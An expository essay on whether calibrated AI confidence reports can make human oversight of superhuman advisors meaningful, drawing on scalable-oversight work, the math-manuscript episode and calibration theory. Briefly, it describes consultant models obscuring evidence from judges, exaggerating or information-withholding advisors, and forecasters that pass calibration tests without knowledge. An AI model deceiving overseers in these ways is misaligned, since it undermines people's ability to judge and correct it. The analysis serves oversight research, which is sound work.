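# Calibrated confidence as a precondition for human oversight of superhuman advisors

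## Advice that overseers cannot check

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person or an institution decides whether to act on the system's recommendations and answers for the result. This is simplest when the overseer knows at least as much as the system. An engineer who reviews an AI's calculations for a bridge can redo them and approve the design because she found them correct. In some fields, however, AI systems now produce work that very few people can follow, and someone still has to decide whether to approve it.

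The advisor is the AI system that gives a recommendation or forecast, and the overseer is the person or body that decides whether to act on it. An overseer who cannot follow the advisor's reasoning can still ask how likely the advice is to be right. The advisor's confidence report is the probability it states in reply. These reports are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims the advisor gives 80% prove true. If the reports are honest and calibrated, and the advisor hands a decision back when it is unsure, people might keep a real say over a system whose work they cannot check. That is far from obvious, though, because the confidence report comes from the same system whose advice is in doubt.

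### Before the decision, after it, or never

Overseers can check some advice before acting on it, even advice they could not have produced. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, use the example of a conference schedule. Drawing up a schedule without clashes may be hard, but an organizer can check a finished one by comparing its speakers and rooms with fixed records.

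The result of other advice comes only later, as is often the case with a medical diagnosis. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) reports that a diagnostic system from Microsoft AI, which he leads, solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at best, according to the company's own figures. A doctor who would seldom find the right diagnosis may still recognize it when she sees it, but she may have to begin treatment before she can tell from the course of the illness whether the system was right. A hospital that follows the system's advice for a year can at least count how often it was right.

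Overseers sometimes never see the outcome that would show whether advice was right. The forum post *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI advisors that warn decision-makers against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. If governments heed the warning and the explosion never comes, they will not learn whether it would have been a disaster. The post assumes AI that is powerful but not superhuman, and says that avoiding the explosion this way depends on the advisors being honest and well calibrated. Governments would have to take both qualities on trust or judge them by the advisors' record on other questions.

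A question is uncheckable if the overseer can neither work out nor verify its answer before having to decide. The diagnosis and the warning are both uncheckable in this sense, but they differ in what the overseer can learn afterwards, which determines whether a track record builds up.

### 722 manuscripts

An AI's work ought to be easiest to check in mathematics, because a proof is either valid or invalid. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs have also been formalized in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos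 matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalized this way. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that some of the unformalized results could contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 math manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI revised another 14, some to repair a proof and one to correct a citation. The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the three withdrawn papers came from a cluster without Lean proofs. Accounts differ on who caught the error. Infobae credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes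 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

A mathematician who wants to build on one of the unformalized results can try to check it by reading it, as mathematicians have always done with each other's work, but this may not be enough. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and could make no sense of the paper. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford is on the team behind First Proof, which tests AI models on research mathematics. He says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the project's first round of results was difficult to check, partly because the models make mistakes that no human with the same vocabulary would make. Referees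 learn where to look for errors by reading human work, so their instincts may be less reliable for proofs written by models.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT, cited by Infobae, expects most of the results in the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the results that lack a Lean proof, which make up more than half of the collection. This overall estimate is useful for judging OpenAI's model but much less useful to someone reading a single manuscript, and OpenAI's own warning about the unformalized results has the same weakness. That reader would want a separate probability for each manuscript and some reason to believe the probabilities.

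The manuscripts with Lean proofs are easier to check, though a machine check can establish less than it appears to. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a faulty proof into Lean. The theorem, which is true, was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, so the machine check succeeded even though the written proof was still wrong.

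Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which the company announced in September 2026. At one point the written paper bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean theorem is weaker than the paper's claim. They say only that the Lean code gives no assurance that the written proof is right, not that the proof is wrong. They also prove that faithfully translating ordinary mathematical prose into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, though a specialist can still compare one particular paper with its code. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code does contain a genuine solution. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem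 is true can therefore be fairly comfortable, but one who wants to reuse a step from the written paper has to check that step herself.

The same article describes a case with overseers in the ordinary sense. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework beneath much of particle physics. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee says it wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. These experts have time to study a question that has a definite answer. An official judging an AI's plan for a power grid may have only a week, a question with no definite answer, and no tool like Lean for checking the plan.

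### Oracles and scalable oversight

The problem predates current AI systems. Writers on AI safety have long discussed the "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. The idea was attractive as a safety measure because an oracle cannot itself move money or run machinery. But people act on its answers, and if they have no way to judge them, an oracle could influence events as much as a system that acts directly. One modern version of the idea is the honest predictor that the research organisation LawZero is trying to build.

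A second body of research, on scalable oversight, examines how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. Some methods break a hard question into easier ones. In another, called debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than either. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions, which resembles the position of an overseer with one advisor. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments with human and AI judges, report that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. These consultants had instructions to argue for their assigned answer whether or not it was true, so an advisor that reports its doubts honestly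 might do better.

Zhang and colleagues try to make the single-advisor arrangement safe by having the human ignore persuasion. In their protocol, the human asks the AI for details and checks each one. Each passed check adds evidence, and the human accepts the claim once the evidence crosses a threshold fixed in advance. The human rejects the claim if any check fails or the rounds run out. The researchers prove that this keeps the probability of ever accepting a false claim below a chosen level, however cleverly the AI answers.

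The proof holds only if each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim. In the conference schedule example, if the schedule violates one of 50 requirements and the organizer checks one at random, she catches the fault with probability 1/50. The AI cannot reduce that probability by arguing well. Because it is so small, she needs many checks, and each extra check is another opportunity for a correct claim to fail because of an inadequate answer or a human mistake. In the accompanying simulations, a second AI model took the place of the human. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some tasks and pairs of models but not for others.

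The overseer cannot run such checks on an uncheckable question. The protocol's mathematics still holds, but she has no inputs for it.

### When an approval means something

The protocol gives a way to state what oversight has to achieve. Let *a* be the rate at which an overseer approves good advice and *b* the rate at which she approves bad advice. An overseer who approves everything has *a* = *b* = 1, one who refuses everything has *a* = *b* = 0, and one who tosses a fair coin has *a* = *b* = 1/2. In all three cases, the decisions give no information about whether the advice is good. Oversight is more than a formality only if *a* is greater than *b*, which requires the decision to depend on something correlated with whether the advice is good. Zhang and colleagues require more than this, setting an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim and a lower limit on the chance of accepting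 a true one.

When an overseer can check advice, she can base her approval on what the check finds. When she can't, she needs another sign of the advice's quality. How convincing the advisor sounds is a bad one, because a capable advisor may be able to argue as well for a poor proposal as for a sound one. The advisor's reported confidence is more promising. If the advisor reports high confidence mostly when its advice is good, an overseer who approves on high reports and refuses on low ones will approve good advice more often than bad, even if she understands none of the reasoning. If the reports do not vary with the quality of the advice, following them will be no better than choosing at random.

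AI companies also use "calibrated" in a looser sense. Suleyman writes that Microsoft AI is working towards a "humanist superintelligence", which he describes as "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits". He contrasts it with an unbounded system that has a high degree of autonomy, and he expects it to consist largely of systems for particular domains. Here "calibrated" means bounded and fitted to a purpose. This does not require accurate probabilities, so a system could stay strictly within its domain and still be wrong half the time when it claims to be 90% sure.

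### A board and its repair proposals

For example, a board might be responsible for a large installation and receive repair proposals from an AI advisor, but be unable to evaluate the engineering. The board gains 4 units of value if it approves a repair that works and loses 6 if it approves one that fails. If it refuses a proposal, it gains and loses nothing.

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed repair will work. Approving it is worth, on average,

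4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 6,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.6. This is the board's action threshold, the probability of success above which acting is better for the overseer than not acting. In general the threshold equals the loss from failure divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, here 6/10. If a failed repair cost 36 instead of 6, the threshold would rise to 36/40, or 90%. The board can work all this out for itself, since it depends only on what the board stands to win and lose. The board does not know *p*.

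Half of the proposals have a true chance of success of 0.8 and the other half 0.2, but only the advisor can tell which are which. Approving a proposal from the better half gains 2 on average, and approving one from the worse half loses 4 on average. A board that approves everything therefore loses an average of 1 per proposal, so without further information it does best to refuse everything and end up with 0. If it could identify the better half and approve only those, it would gain an average of 1 per proposal received.

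The board will learn only slowly from experience. One in five of the better repairs fails and one in five of the worse ones works, so a single outcome is weak evidence of whether an approval was wise. When the board refuses a repair, it never finds out whether the repair would have worked.

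## What calibration means and what it does not guarantee

Suppose the advisor in the repair example reports 0.8 for each repair in the better half and 0.2 for each one in the worse half. These are the true chances of success, so its reports are calibrated.

More exactly, let *Y* be 1 if a repair works and 0 if it fails, and let *f* be the probability that the advisor reports. The reports are calibrated if

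P(*Y* = 1 | *f* = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that the advisor uses. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, applies the idea to weather forecasts and notes that nobody needs to know the "true" chance of rain on a given day to check them. The check uses only forecasts and outcomes, so an overseer can carry it out without understanding how the advisor arrived at its reports.

### Measuring calibration error

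An advisor that reports 0.81 one day and 0.793 the next may never give the same number twice, and then there is no frequency to compare with any of its reports. Researchers therefore sort the reports into bins, for example 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between reports and results, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*) |*y*ₖ − *f*ₖ|

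Here *n* is the total number of reports, *n*ₖ the number in bin *k*, *f*ₖ the average report in that bin, and *y*ₖ the share of its cases that turned out well. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) uses the same formula for weather forecasts, treating each permitted forecast as its own bin.

For example, an advisor might give 60 repairs a 0.9 chance of working and another 40 a 0.3 chance. If 48 of the 60 work, the success rate is 0.8 and the gap is 0.1. If 12 of the 40 work, the gap is zero. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

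Real gaps can be much larger. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, cite Philip Tetlock's study of predictions by political and economic pundits between 1985 and 2005. The optimists gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that happened 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that happened 12% of the time.

The ECE depends on how the researcher draws the bins. Suppose the advisor gives half of a group of repairs a 0.65 chance of working and the other half a 0.95 chance, and 80% of each half work. A single bin from 0.5 to 1 shows no error, while narrower bins show a gap of 0.15 for each half. If the bins are very narrow, each contains few cases, and chance alone creates gaps. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, point out that even a forecaster who reports the exact probabilities can fail a strict calibration test after one day. If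 he truthfully gives rain an 80% chance, his measured error that day is at least 0.2 whether or not it rains.

### The Brier score and its three parts

Another advisor reports 0.5 for every repair. Since half of all the repairs work, its reports are perfectly calibrated too. But they are useless, because 0.5 is below the board's threshold of 0.6, so the board refuses every repair, as it would with no advisor.

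The Brier score separates the two advisors. It is the average squared difference between report and outcome,

*B* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)²,

and lower is better. When the honest advisor reports 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the repair works and 0.64 if it fails, which averages 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Its reports of 0.2 also average 0.16. The advisor that always says 0.5 scores 0.25 every time. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an advisor gets the best expected score by stating its true probability, provided the report does not affect what happens.

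Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as two separate jobs. The forecaster sorts cases into bins and then puts a number on each bin. Calibration error measures how far the numbers are from the success rates in their bins. Refinement, the average variance of the outcomes within the bins, measures how well the forecaster has sorted. The Brier score is the sum of the two. Since the total variance of the outcomes is the variance within bins plus the variance between them, refinement splits again, and the score becomes

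Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- Calibration error is Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*f*ₖ − *y*ₖ)², the squared counterpart of the ECE.
- Resolution is Σₖ (*n*ₖ/*n*)(*y*ₖ − *ȳ*)², where *ȳ* is the success rate over all cases. It is high when the reports separate cases that turn out well from cases that turn out badly.
- Uncertainty is *ȳ*(1 − *ȳ*). It depends only on the overall success rate, so the advisor can do nothing about it.

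In the example, the uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Neither advisor has any calibration error. The honest advisor has a resolution of 0.3² = 0.09, so its score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The always-0.5 advisor has a resolution of zero, so its score is 0.25.

An exaggerating advisor might sort the repairs just as well as the honest one but report 0.95 and 0.05. The table compares all three. Its last two columns give the board's average gain per proposal if it takes the reports at face value, first when a failed repair costs 6 and then when it costs 36. The higher cost raises the threshold to 0.9.

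| Advisor | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Gain, failure costs 6 | Gain, failure costs 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.8 and 0.2) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerating (0.95 and 0.05) | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 1 | −2 |

At the lower cost, the exaggeration does no harm, because 0.95 and 0.8 are both above 0.6. At the higher cost, the board approves repairs that it should refuse and loses 4 on each. It would have done better with the advisor that always says 0.5, even though the exaggerating advisor has the better Brier score.

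A board that keeps records can correct the exaggeration. Once it has seen that repairs reported at 0.95 work about 80% of the time, it can read "0.95" as 0.8. Foster and Hart prove that this works in general: replacing each forecast with the past success rate of forecasts with the same number lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by at least the calibration error. This correction cannot help with the advisor that always says 0.5, because the board cannot tell for itself which repairs are more likely to work. Poor resolution is therefore a bigger problem than poor calibration for an overseer who sees the results. An overseer who never sees them, as with the warning about an intelligence explosion, cannot make the correction, so she needs the reports to be calibrated from the start. The board is partly in this position too, because it never sees whether the repairs it refuses would have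 worked.

Many calibrated advisors fall between the honest one and the useless one, revealing only part of what they know. Jain and Perchet illustrate this with ten days of weather. A forecaster who reports the true chances of 80% and 20% passes their calibration test on this record, and so does one who blurs these into 60% and 40%. We cannot tell from the test whether the second forecaster knows less or is withholding information, a practice called pooling.

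### What calibration guarantees

Calibration still lets the board take the advisor's reports at face value without regret. Regret is how much more the board could have gained by responding to each report in the way that turned out best on average for that report. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that the regret from taking reports at face value is exactly the calibration error, measured in the units of the particular decision. When a failure costs 36, the board's regret with the exaggerating advisor is 2 per proposal, because it should have refused the repairs reported at 0.95. With calibrated reports the regret is zero. The paper proves that this holds for every decision maker whose gains and losses are bounded, so the advisor does not have to know what the board stands to win or lose.

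*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) shows that a forecaster who optimises for any single scoring rule, including the Brier score, may still leave some decision makers with high regret. It also shows that calibration is stricter than necessary to avoid this, since some miscalibrated forecasts also give every decision maker low regret.

Regret compares the board's results only with the best it could have done using the same reports. The board has no regret with the always-0.5 advisor, because refusing everything is the best response to a report that never changes. But it still misses the average gain of 1 per proposal that it would have made with the honest advisor.

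### Why the advisor expects to be calibrated

Dawid's main theorem explains why an overseer would learn little by asking an advisor whether its reports are calibrated. A forecaster is coherent if nobody can offer it a set of bets that it considers fair but is certain to lose money on. Dawid shows that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain, in advance, of being calibrated in the long run.

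The proof uses the forecaster's own probabilities. His forecast for tomorrow is, by definition, the average outcome he expects given everything he knows today, so his expected error is zero every day. According to his own probabilities, his average error over a long series will then tend to zero with probability one. This remains true if someone else chooses which days to count, as long as she chooses each day before its outcome is known.

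Dawid finds this result troubling. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. A coherent forecaster has to treat this as a run of bad luck and expect half of the future maximums to fall short. If he corrects his forecasts because of his poor record, he is no longer coherent. Dawid responds that a forecaster should treat his own probabilities as tentatively as a computer program for medical diagnosis, which its users change or discard when its predictions fail. Dawid admits that this is incoherent.

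Coherence is also easy to achieve. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane notes that a person who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. That person also expects to be calibrated, and would be proved wrong within days. Dawid shows that a forecaster will become calibrated if his model of the weather includes the true process and he keeps learning from the results. But an overseer cannot judge whether an AI advisor's model includes the true process, and a coherent advisor will predict that it is calibrated either way.

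### Passing the test without knowing anything

Dawid thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that a coherent forecaster could be sure of calibration however the weather turned out. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) gave a one-page proof that none could. In his example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast, which can be worked out in advance because the forecaster follows a fixed rule. If the forecast is 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 percentage points higher, so a forecast of 30% means a chance of 80%. If the forecast is above 50%, the chance is one minus the forecast, so a forecast of 70% means a chance of 30%. The forecast never equals the actual chance of rain, and the forecaster is badly miscalibrated.

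Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, show that a forecaster who chooses among several forecasts partly at random can bring them as close as he likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence of weather, without knowing any meteorology. Randomising works because even an adversary choosing the weather could not know in advance which forecast to work against. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true, and it appeared seven years after the first technical report.

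Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker", who decides each day whether it rains. The rainmaker knows all past forecasts and weather but not today's forecast, which the forecaster draws at random. The argument has three steps.

1. Suppose the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy. He could then work out the chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest permitted forecast. Over enough days the frequency of rain would be close to each forecast he used, so his calibration error would be small. He therefore has a good reply to every strategy the rainmaker might use.
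2. The number of days and the number of permitted forecasts are finite. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game of this kind, a player who has a good reply to each of the opponent's strategies also has a single randomised strategy that does as well against all of them.
3. The forecaster can use that single strategy without knowing anything about the rainmaker.

Hart also shows that with *N* permitted forecasts, *N*³ days are enough to bring the expected calibration error down to 1/*N*. That is 1,000 days for an error of 0.1 and a million days for an error of 0.01.

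The theorem means that a good calibration record cannot rule out ignorance, though it gives no reason to suspect any particular advisor of it. Foster and Hart conclude in *Calibeating* that experts should be judged by the Brier score rather than by a calibration test alone. This would work well in the repair example, because an advisor that cannot tell the repairs apart cannot expect to score below 0.25. But the board cannot know what score to demand. The best possible score is 0.16 only because the true chances are 0.8 and 0.2. If some further fact about each repair settled whether it would work, an advisor that knew the fact could score zero, and 0.16 would be a mediocre result.

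Other tests run into the same difficulty. Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a finite number of forecasts. If such a test is almost certain to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, then some forecaster who knows nothing is almost certain to pass it too. The survey also lists ways around the theorem. One is to compare forecasters with each other, which can distinguish a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who does not. This helps less if none of them knows the true probabilities, since all of them may still pass. Another is to exploit the limits of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

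### Calibration within groups

Now suppose the advisor's reports of 0.8 cover two kinds of repair. Of every three, two are pump repairs that work 95% of the time and one is a valve repair that works 50% of the time. The average is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.5)/3 = 0.8, so the reports are still calibrated. But the board loses an average of 1 each time it approves a valve repair, when it expects to gain 2 based on the report.

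Multicalibration rules this out. For a chosen collection of groups, it requires the reports to be calibrated within every group *G* at once:

P(*Y* = 1 | *f* = *p*, case in *G*) = *p*

If the collection includes pumps and valves, the advisor has to give the two kinds of repair different reports. The board can then take the reports at face value for each kind with no regret. An advisor that reports the overall success rate for every case fails multicalibration if the groups have different success rates, so multicalibration also ensures some resolution. It does not require the reports to reflect differences within a group. The advisor might report 0.5 for valve repairs when some have a 0.9 chance of success and others have a 0.1 chance. Second-order calibration would require the advisor to reveal that difference.

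Whether a forecaster is calibrated depends on how the days are grouped. In an example from Foster and Vohra's survey, the weather alternates between two dry days and two wet ones, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. He is calibrated over all days, and over the odd and even days separately, but not over the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

In his lecture slides *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, Roth explains that true probabilities would be right on average within every group anyone could define. We generally can't obtain them, but a particular task may need this property only for some groups. He presents an algorithm that approximately achieves it for any finite list of groups, even if an adversary picks the outcomes. The algorithm makes multicalibration practical, but it also means an advisor can achieve multicalibration by learning success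 rates from past results, without understanding pumps or valves.

### Calibration for particular decisions

The board only ever approves or refuses, so it may not need every number to be right. Decision calibration requires the reports to be correct on average among the cases that lead to each action. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration*, define it by the condition

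E[*Y* − *f* | the best response to *f* is *a*] = 0

for every action *a* open to each decision maker in question. For the board, this means that the average report among the repairs it approves matches their success rate, and likewise for the repairs it refuses.

The advisor that reports 0.65 for half of the better repairs and 0.95 for the other half, when both halves work 80% of the time, meets this condition at the threshold of 0.6. The board approves all of these repairs, the average report is 0.8, and 80% of the repairs work. Tang and colleagues prove that decision makers have no swap regret when this condition holds, meaning they could not do better by replacing one action with another every time they took it. The board would not gain by refusing every repair it approved or by approving every repair it refused. If the condition holds only approximately, the possible gain is at most proportional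 to the error.

This guarantee covers only the decisions for which somebody has checked the condition. If the cost of a failed repair rises to 36, the board approves only the repairs reported at 0.95, and it loses 4 on each. Full calibration would have protected the board from this change. Decision calibration also does not require the advisor to be informative. Tang and colleagues note that a constant report of the overall success rate satisfies it, and they show how a forecaster can choose the qualifying reports that best serve its own ends.

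### One case and many records

All of these properties describe a series of reports, but the board has to judge a single proposal. Suppose the advisor gives a proposed valve repair a 0.8 probability of success. The board could judge this report by the advisor's record on all its reports of 0.8, on its reports about valves, or on its reports about valves of this age and make. Each record may show a different success rate, and choosing which one to use is what philosophers call the reference-class problem.

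*The calibration question* (1984), a paper in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, claims that long-run frequencies have no relevance to the probability of any particular event. It instead treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion, but under its definition every coherent person is well calibrated, which would not help the board choose between advisors. The paper's objection to long-run frequencies also seems too strong for a board that decides on hundreds of similar repairs. The board's total gain depends on how often the repairs work, so a rule that does well on average is worth having even if it does little to predict whether the next valve repair will work.

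The natural remedy is to use only past cases that resemble the present one in every relevant respect. Dawid doubts that anyone could select such cases in practice, or that different forecasters would agree on the selection. A narrower selection also contains fewer cases. If the advisor has reported 0.8 for 400 earlier repairs and 320 of them worked, the board can place the long-run success rate between roughly 0.76 and 0.84. If only 16 of the 400 involved valves like this one and 13 of those worked, the rate for such valves could be anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The full record gives a precise estimate that may not apply to this valve, and the 16 more relevant cases barely show that approval is worthwhile. If the advisor proposes a kind of repair that nobody has tried before, the board has no such cases and must judge for itself whether the record on other repairs applies.

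## The argument that calibrated confidence makes oversight meaningful

The board in the repair example knows nothing about valves, but it knows what a breakdown would cost and how much risk it is willing to take. The case for overseeing an advisor through its confidence reports starts from this split:

1. The overseer cannot judge the advice on its content.
2. The overseer can judge what is at stake, and so can set an action threshold.
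3. A calibrated and informative confidence report tells her on which side of the threshold a case falls.
4. The overseer's values therefore govern the decision, although the facts come from the advisor.

Courts have long had to judge advice on subjects they do not understand. In *Embracing Deference*, Cheng, Currier and Hampton quote the American judge Learned Hand, who asked how a jury could judge between two experts when experts were called because the jury was incompetent to decide the matter itself. But lawmakers don't need to know forensic science to decide how sure a jury must be before it convicts.

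### What honest reports are worth

Honest reports are worth 1.0 per proposal to the board, because they let it approve only the better half of the repairs instead of refusing everything. A board that knew in advance which repairs would work would approve only those and gain 4 on half of the proposals, or 2 per proposal, which is twice the value of honest reports.

The board's approval also becomes evidence that a repair will work. By approving the better half, the board approves 80% of the repairs that would work and 20% of those that would fail, even though it understands none of the advice.

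The value of the reports depends on the size of the loss from a failed repair. In the table, that loss varies while the gain from a working repair stays at 4.

| Cost of a failed repair | Threshold | Best choice without reports | Best choice with honest reports | Value of reports per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | Approve all | Approve all | 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 | Approve all | Approve the better half | 0.4 |
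| 6 | 0.6 | Refuse all | Approve the better half | 1.0 |
| 36 | 0.9 | Refuse all | Refuse all | 0 |

The reports help the board only if its threshold lies between 0.2 and 0.8, because otherwise neither report can change its decision. A board with a threshold of 0.9 needs an advisor with better resolution, one that can identify some repairs with a chance of success above 0.9. These figures also assume that the board follows its own threshold, which people often fail to do even when they have calibrated numbers.

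### Adopting an expert's probability

In this arithmetic, the board treats the advisor's 0.8 as its own probability. Philosophers have tried to work out when this is reasonable. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher Adam Elga describes how he relies on his local weather forecaster: if her probability of rain is 60%, so is his. He calls her an expert about the weather, adapting a term that Haim Gaifman introduced in 1988. In symbols, the overseer treats the advisor as an expert about *A* if

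P(*A* | the advisor's probability for *A* is *x*) = *x*

for every *x*. This looks like the definition of calibration, but P now stands for the overseer's own beliefs. An advisor might be calibrated without her believing it, and she might treat a badly calibrated advisor as an expert. To adopt the 0.8, the board must already believe that repairs with this report have a 0.8 chance of working. It must also know nothing relevant that the advisor doesn't.

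Overseers often know something the advisor doesn't. Suppose the advisor reports 0.8, and the board then learns that the only crew trained to fit this valve has resigned. Elga's second category, the "guru", covers this situation. A guru is someone whose way of responding to evidence one trusts, even though one has evidence that she lacks. The overseer should believe what she expects the guru would believe given the extra evidence. The board should therefore tell the advisor about the crew and ask for a new report. To rely on the new number, the board must believe that the advisor responds well to new information, and a good record on ordinary repairs is only partial evidence of that.

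### Experts who doubt themselves

An overseer cannot match a modest expert's probabilities on every question without contradicting herself. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call an expert modest if it is less than certain that its opinions are the ones to rely on. (They use "deference" for what is here called reliance.) Suppose the board wants to rely on whichever of two AI systems is the better engineer, and system A gives a probability of 80% that it is the better one. If the board assumes that A is better, it has to be certain of that under the assumption. But if it copied A's probabilities there, it would be only 80% sure.

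Ned Hall, David Lewis and others proposed a repair. An overseer who learns what the expert's opinions are should adopt the opinions the expert would have if it learned the same thing. System A would then be certain of its own standing, which removes the contradiction.

Dorst and colleagues show that Hall's principle is too weak. Suppose a fault is in either the pump or the valve, and the overseer considers each equally likely. The advisor always gives 80% to the wrong part. Both of them know this, but the advisor does not know what its own report is. The overseer satisfies Hall's principle, because on learning that the advisor favours the valve she concludes that the fault is in the pump, and the advisor would conclude the same if it learned its own report. Yet if she let the advisor choose which part to replace, it would choose the wrong one every time. Hall's principle requires her to trust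 only what the advisor would think if it knew its own report, which may be very different from what it reports.

### Letting the expert choose

Dorst and colleagues propose a different test. You should rely on an expert if, in any decision, you would rather let the expert's probabilities determine the choice than choose for yourself. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. Let *S* be the policy of always taking the option that looks best by the expert's probabilities. The test requires

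E(*S*) ≥ E(*O*) for every available option *O*.

The overseer computes both sides with her own probabilities and payoffs, before she learns what the expert thinks. The expert supplies probabilities but has no say in what the outcomes are worth, as the argument for oversight requires.

They prove that this test is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. For every quantity *X* and every number *t*,

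E(*X* | the expert's estimate of *X* is at least *t*) ≥ *t*.

If you learn that the expert's estimate is at least *t*, your own estimate should be at least *t*. The condition also implies that if you learn the expert's estimate is at most *t*, yours should be at most *t*.

The board's decision shows why the two are connected. Let *X* be the gain from approving a repair. The advisor estimates *X* to be zero or more exactly when it reports 0.6 or more. Under Total Trust, the board expects an average gain of zero or more from repairs that reach this threshold, so approving them is at least as good as refusing every repair. It expects an average gain of zero or less from the rest, so approving those too would not help.

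Now suppose Total Trust fails, so that when the advisor estimates *X* at *t* or more, the overseer expects less than *t*. If she were offered a choice between *X* and a fixed payment just below *t*, the advisor would take *X* in exactly the cases where she would rather have the payment, so she would not want to let the advisor choose for her.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that an overseer has Total Trust in an expert exactly when she expects its estimates to be at least as accurate as hers under every proper scoring rule, including rules for estimates of quantities. A better Brier score alone is not enough for Total Trust. The exaggerating advisor scores better than a constant report of 0.5, yet the board loses by following it when a failed repair costs 36.

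To apply Total Trust, the overseer needs a belief about averages on each side of a threshold, which is a weaker requirement than the one for adopting the expert's exact number. She still needs a reason for that belief, and a board with a long record of repairs may find one in that record. Dorst and colleagues describe what it is to rely on an expert, but leave open how someone who knows less could recognise an expert worth relying on.

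### Is calibration necessary?

An advisor can be worth relying on without being perfectly calibrated. *Local Trust*, a forum post based on the work of Dorst and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, a forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. Before hearing her forecast, you think rain is 40% likely. If you learned only that her forecast was at least 75%, your probability would rise to 75%. If you learned that it was exactly 75%, your probability would be 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident.

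You would still do better to let Alice decide any bet on rain than to decide it yourself without her forecast. Take a bet worth accepting only if the chance of rain is above 72%. When Alice says 75%, the chance is really 70%, so she makes a small mistake by accepting. But she also accepts when she is certain of rain, and across both kinds of day it rains 75% of the time, so the bet pays on average. You would do better still if you could hear her forecast first and read her 75% as 70%.

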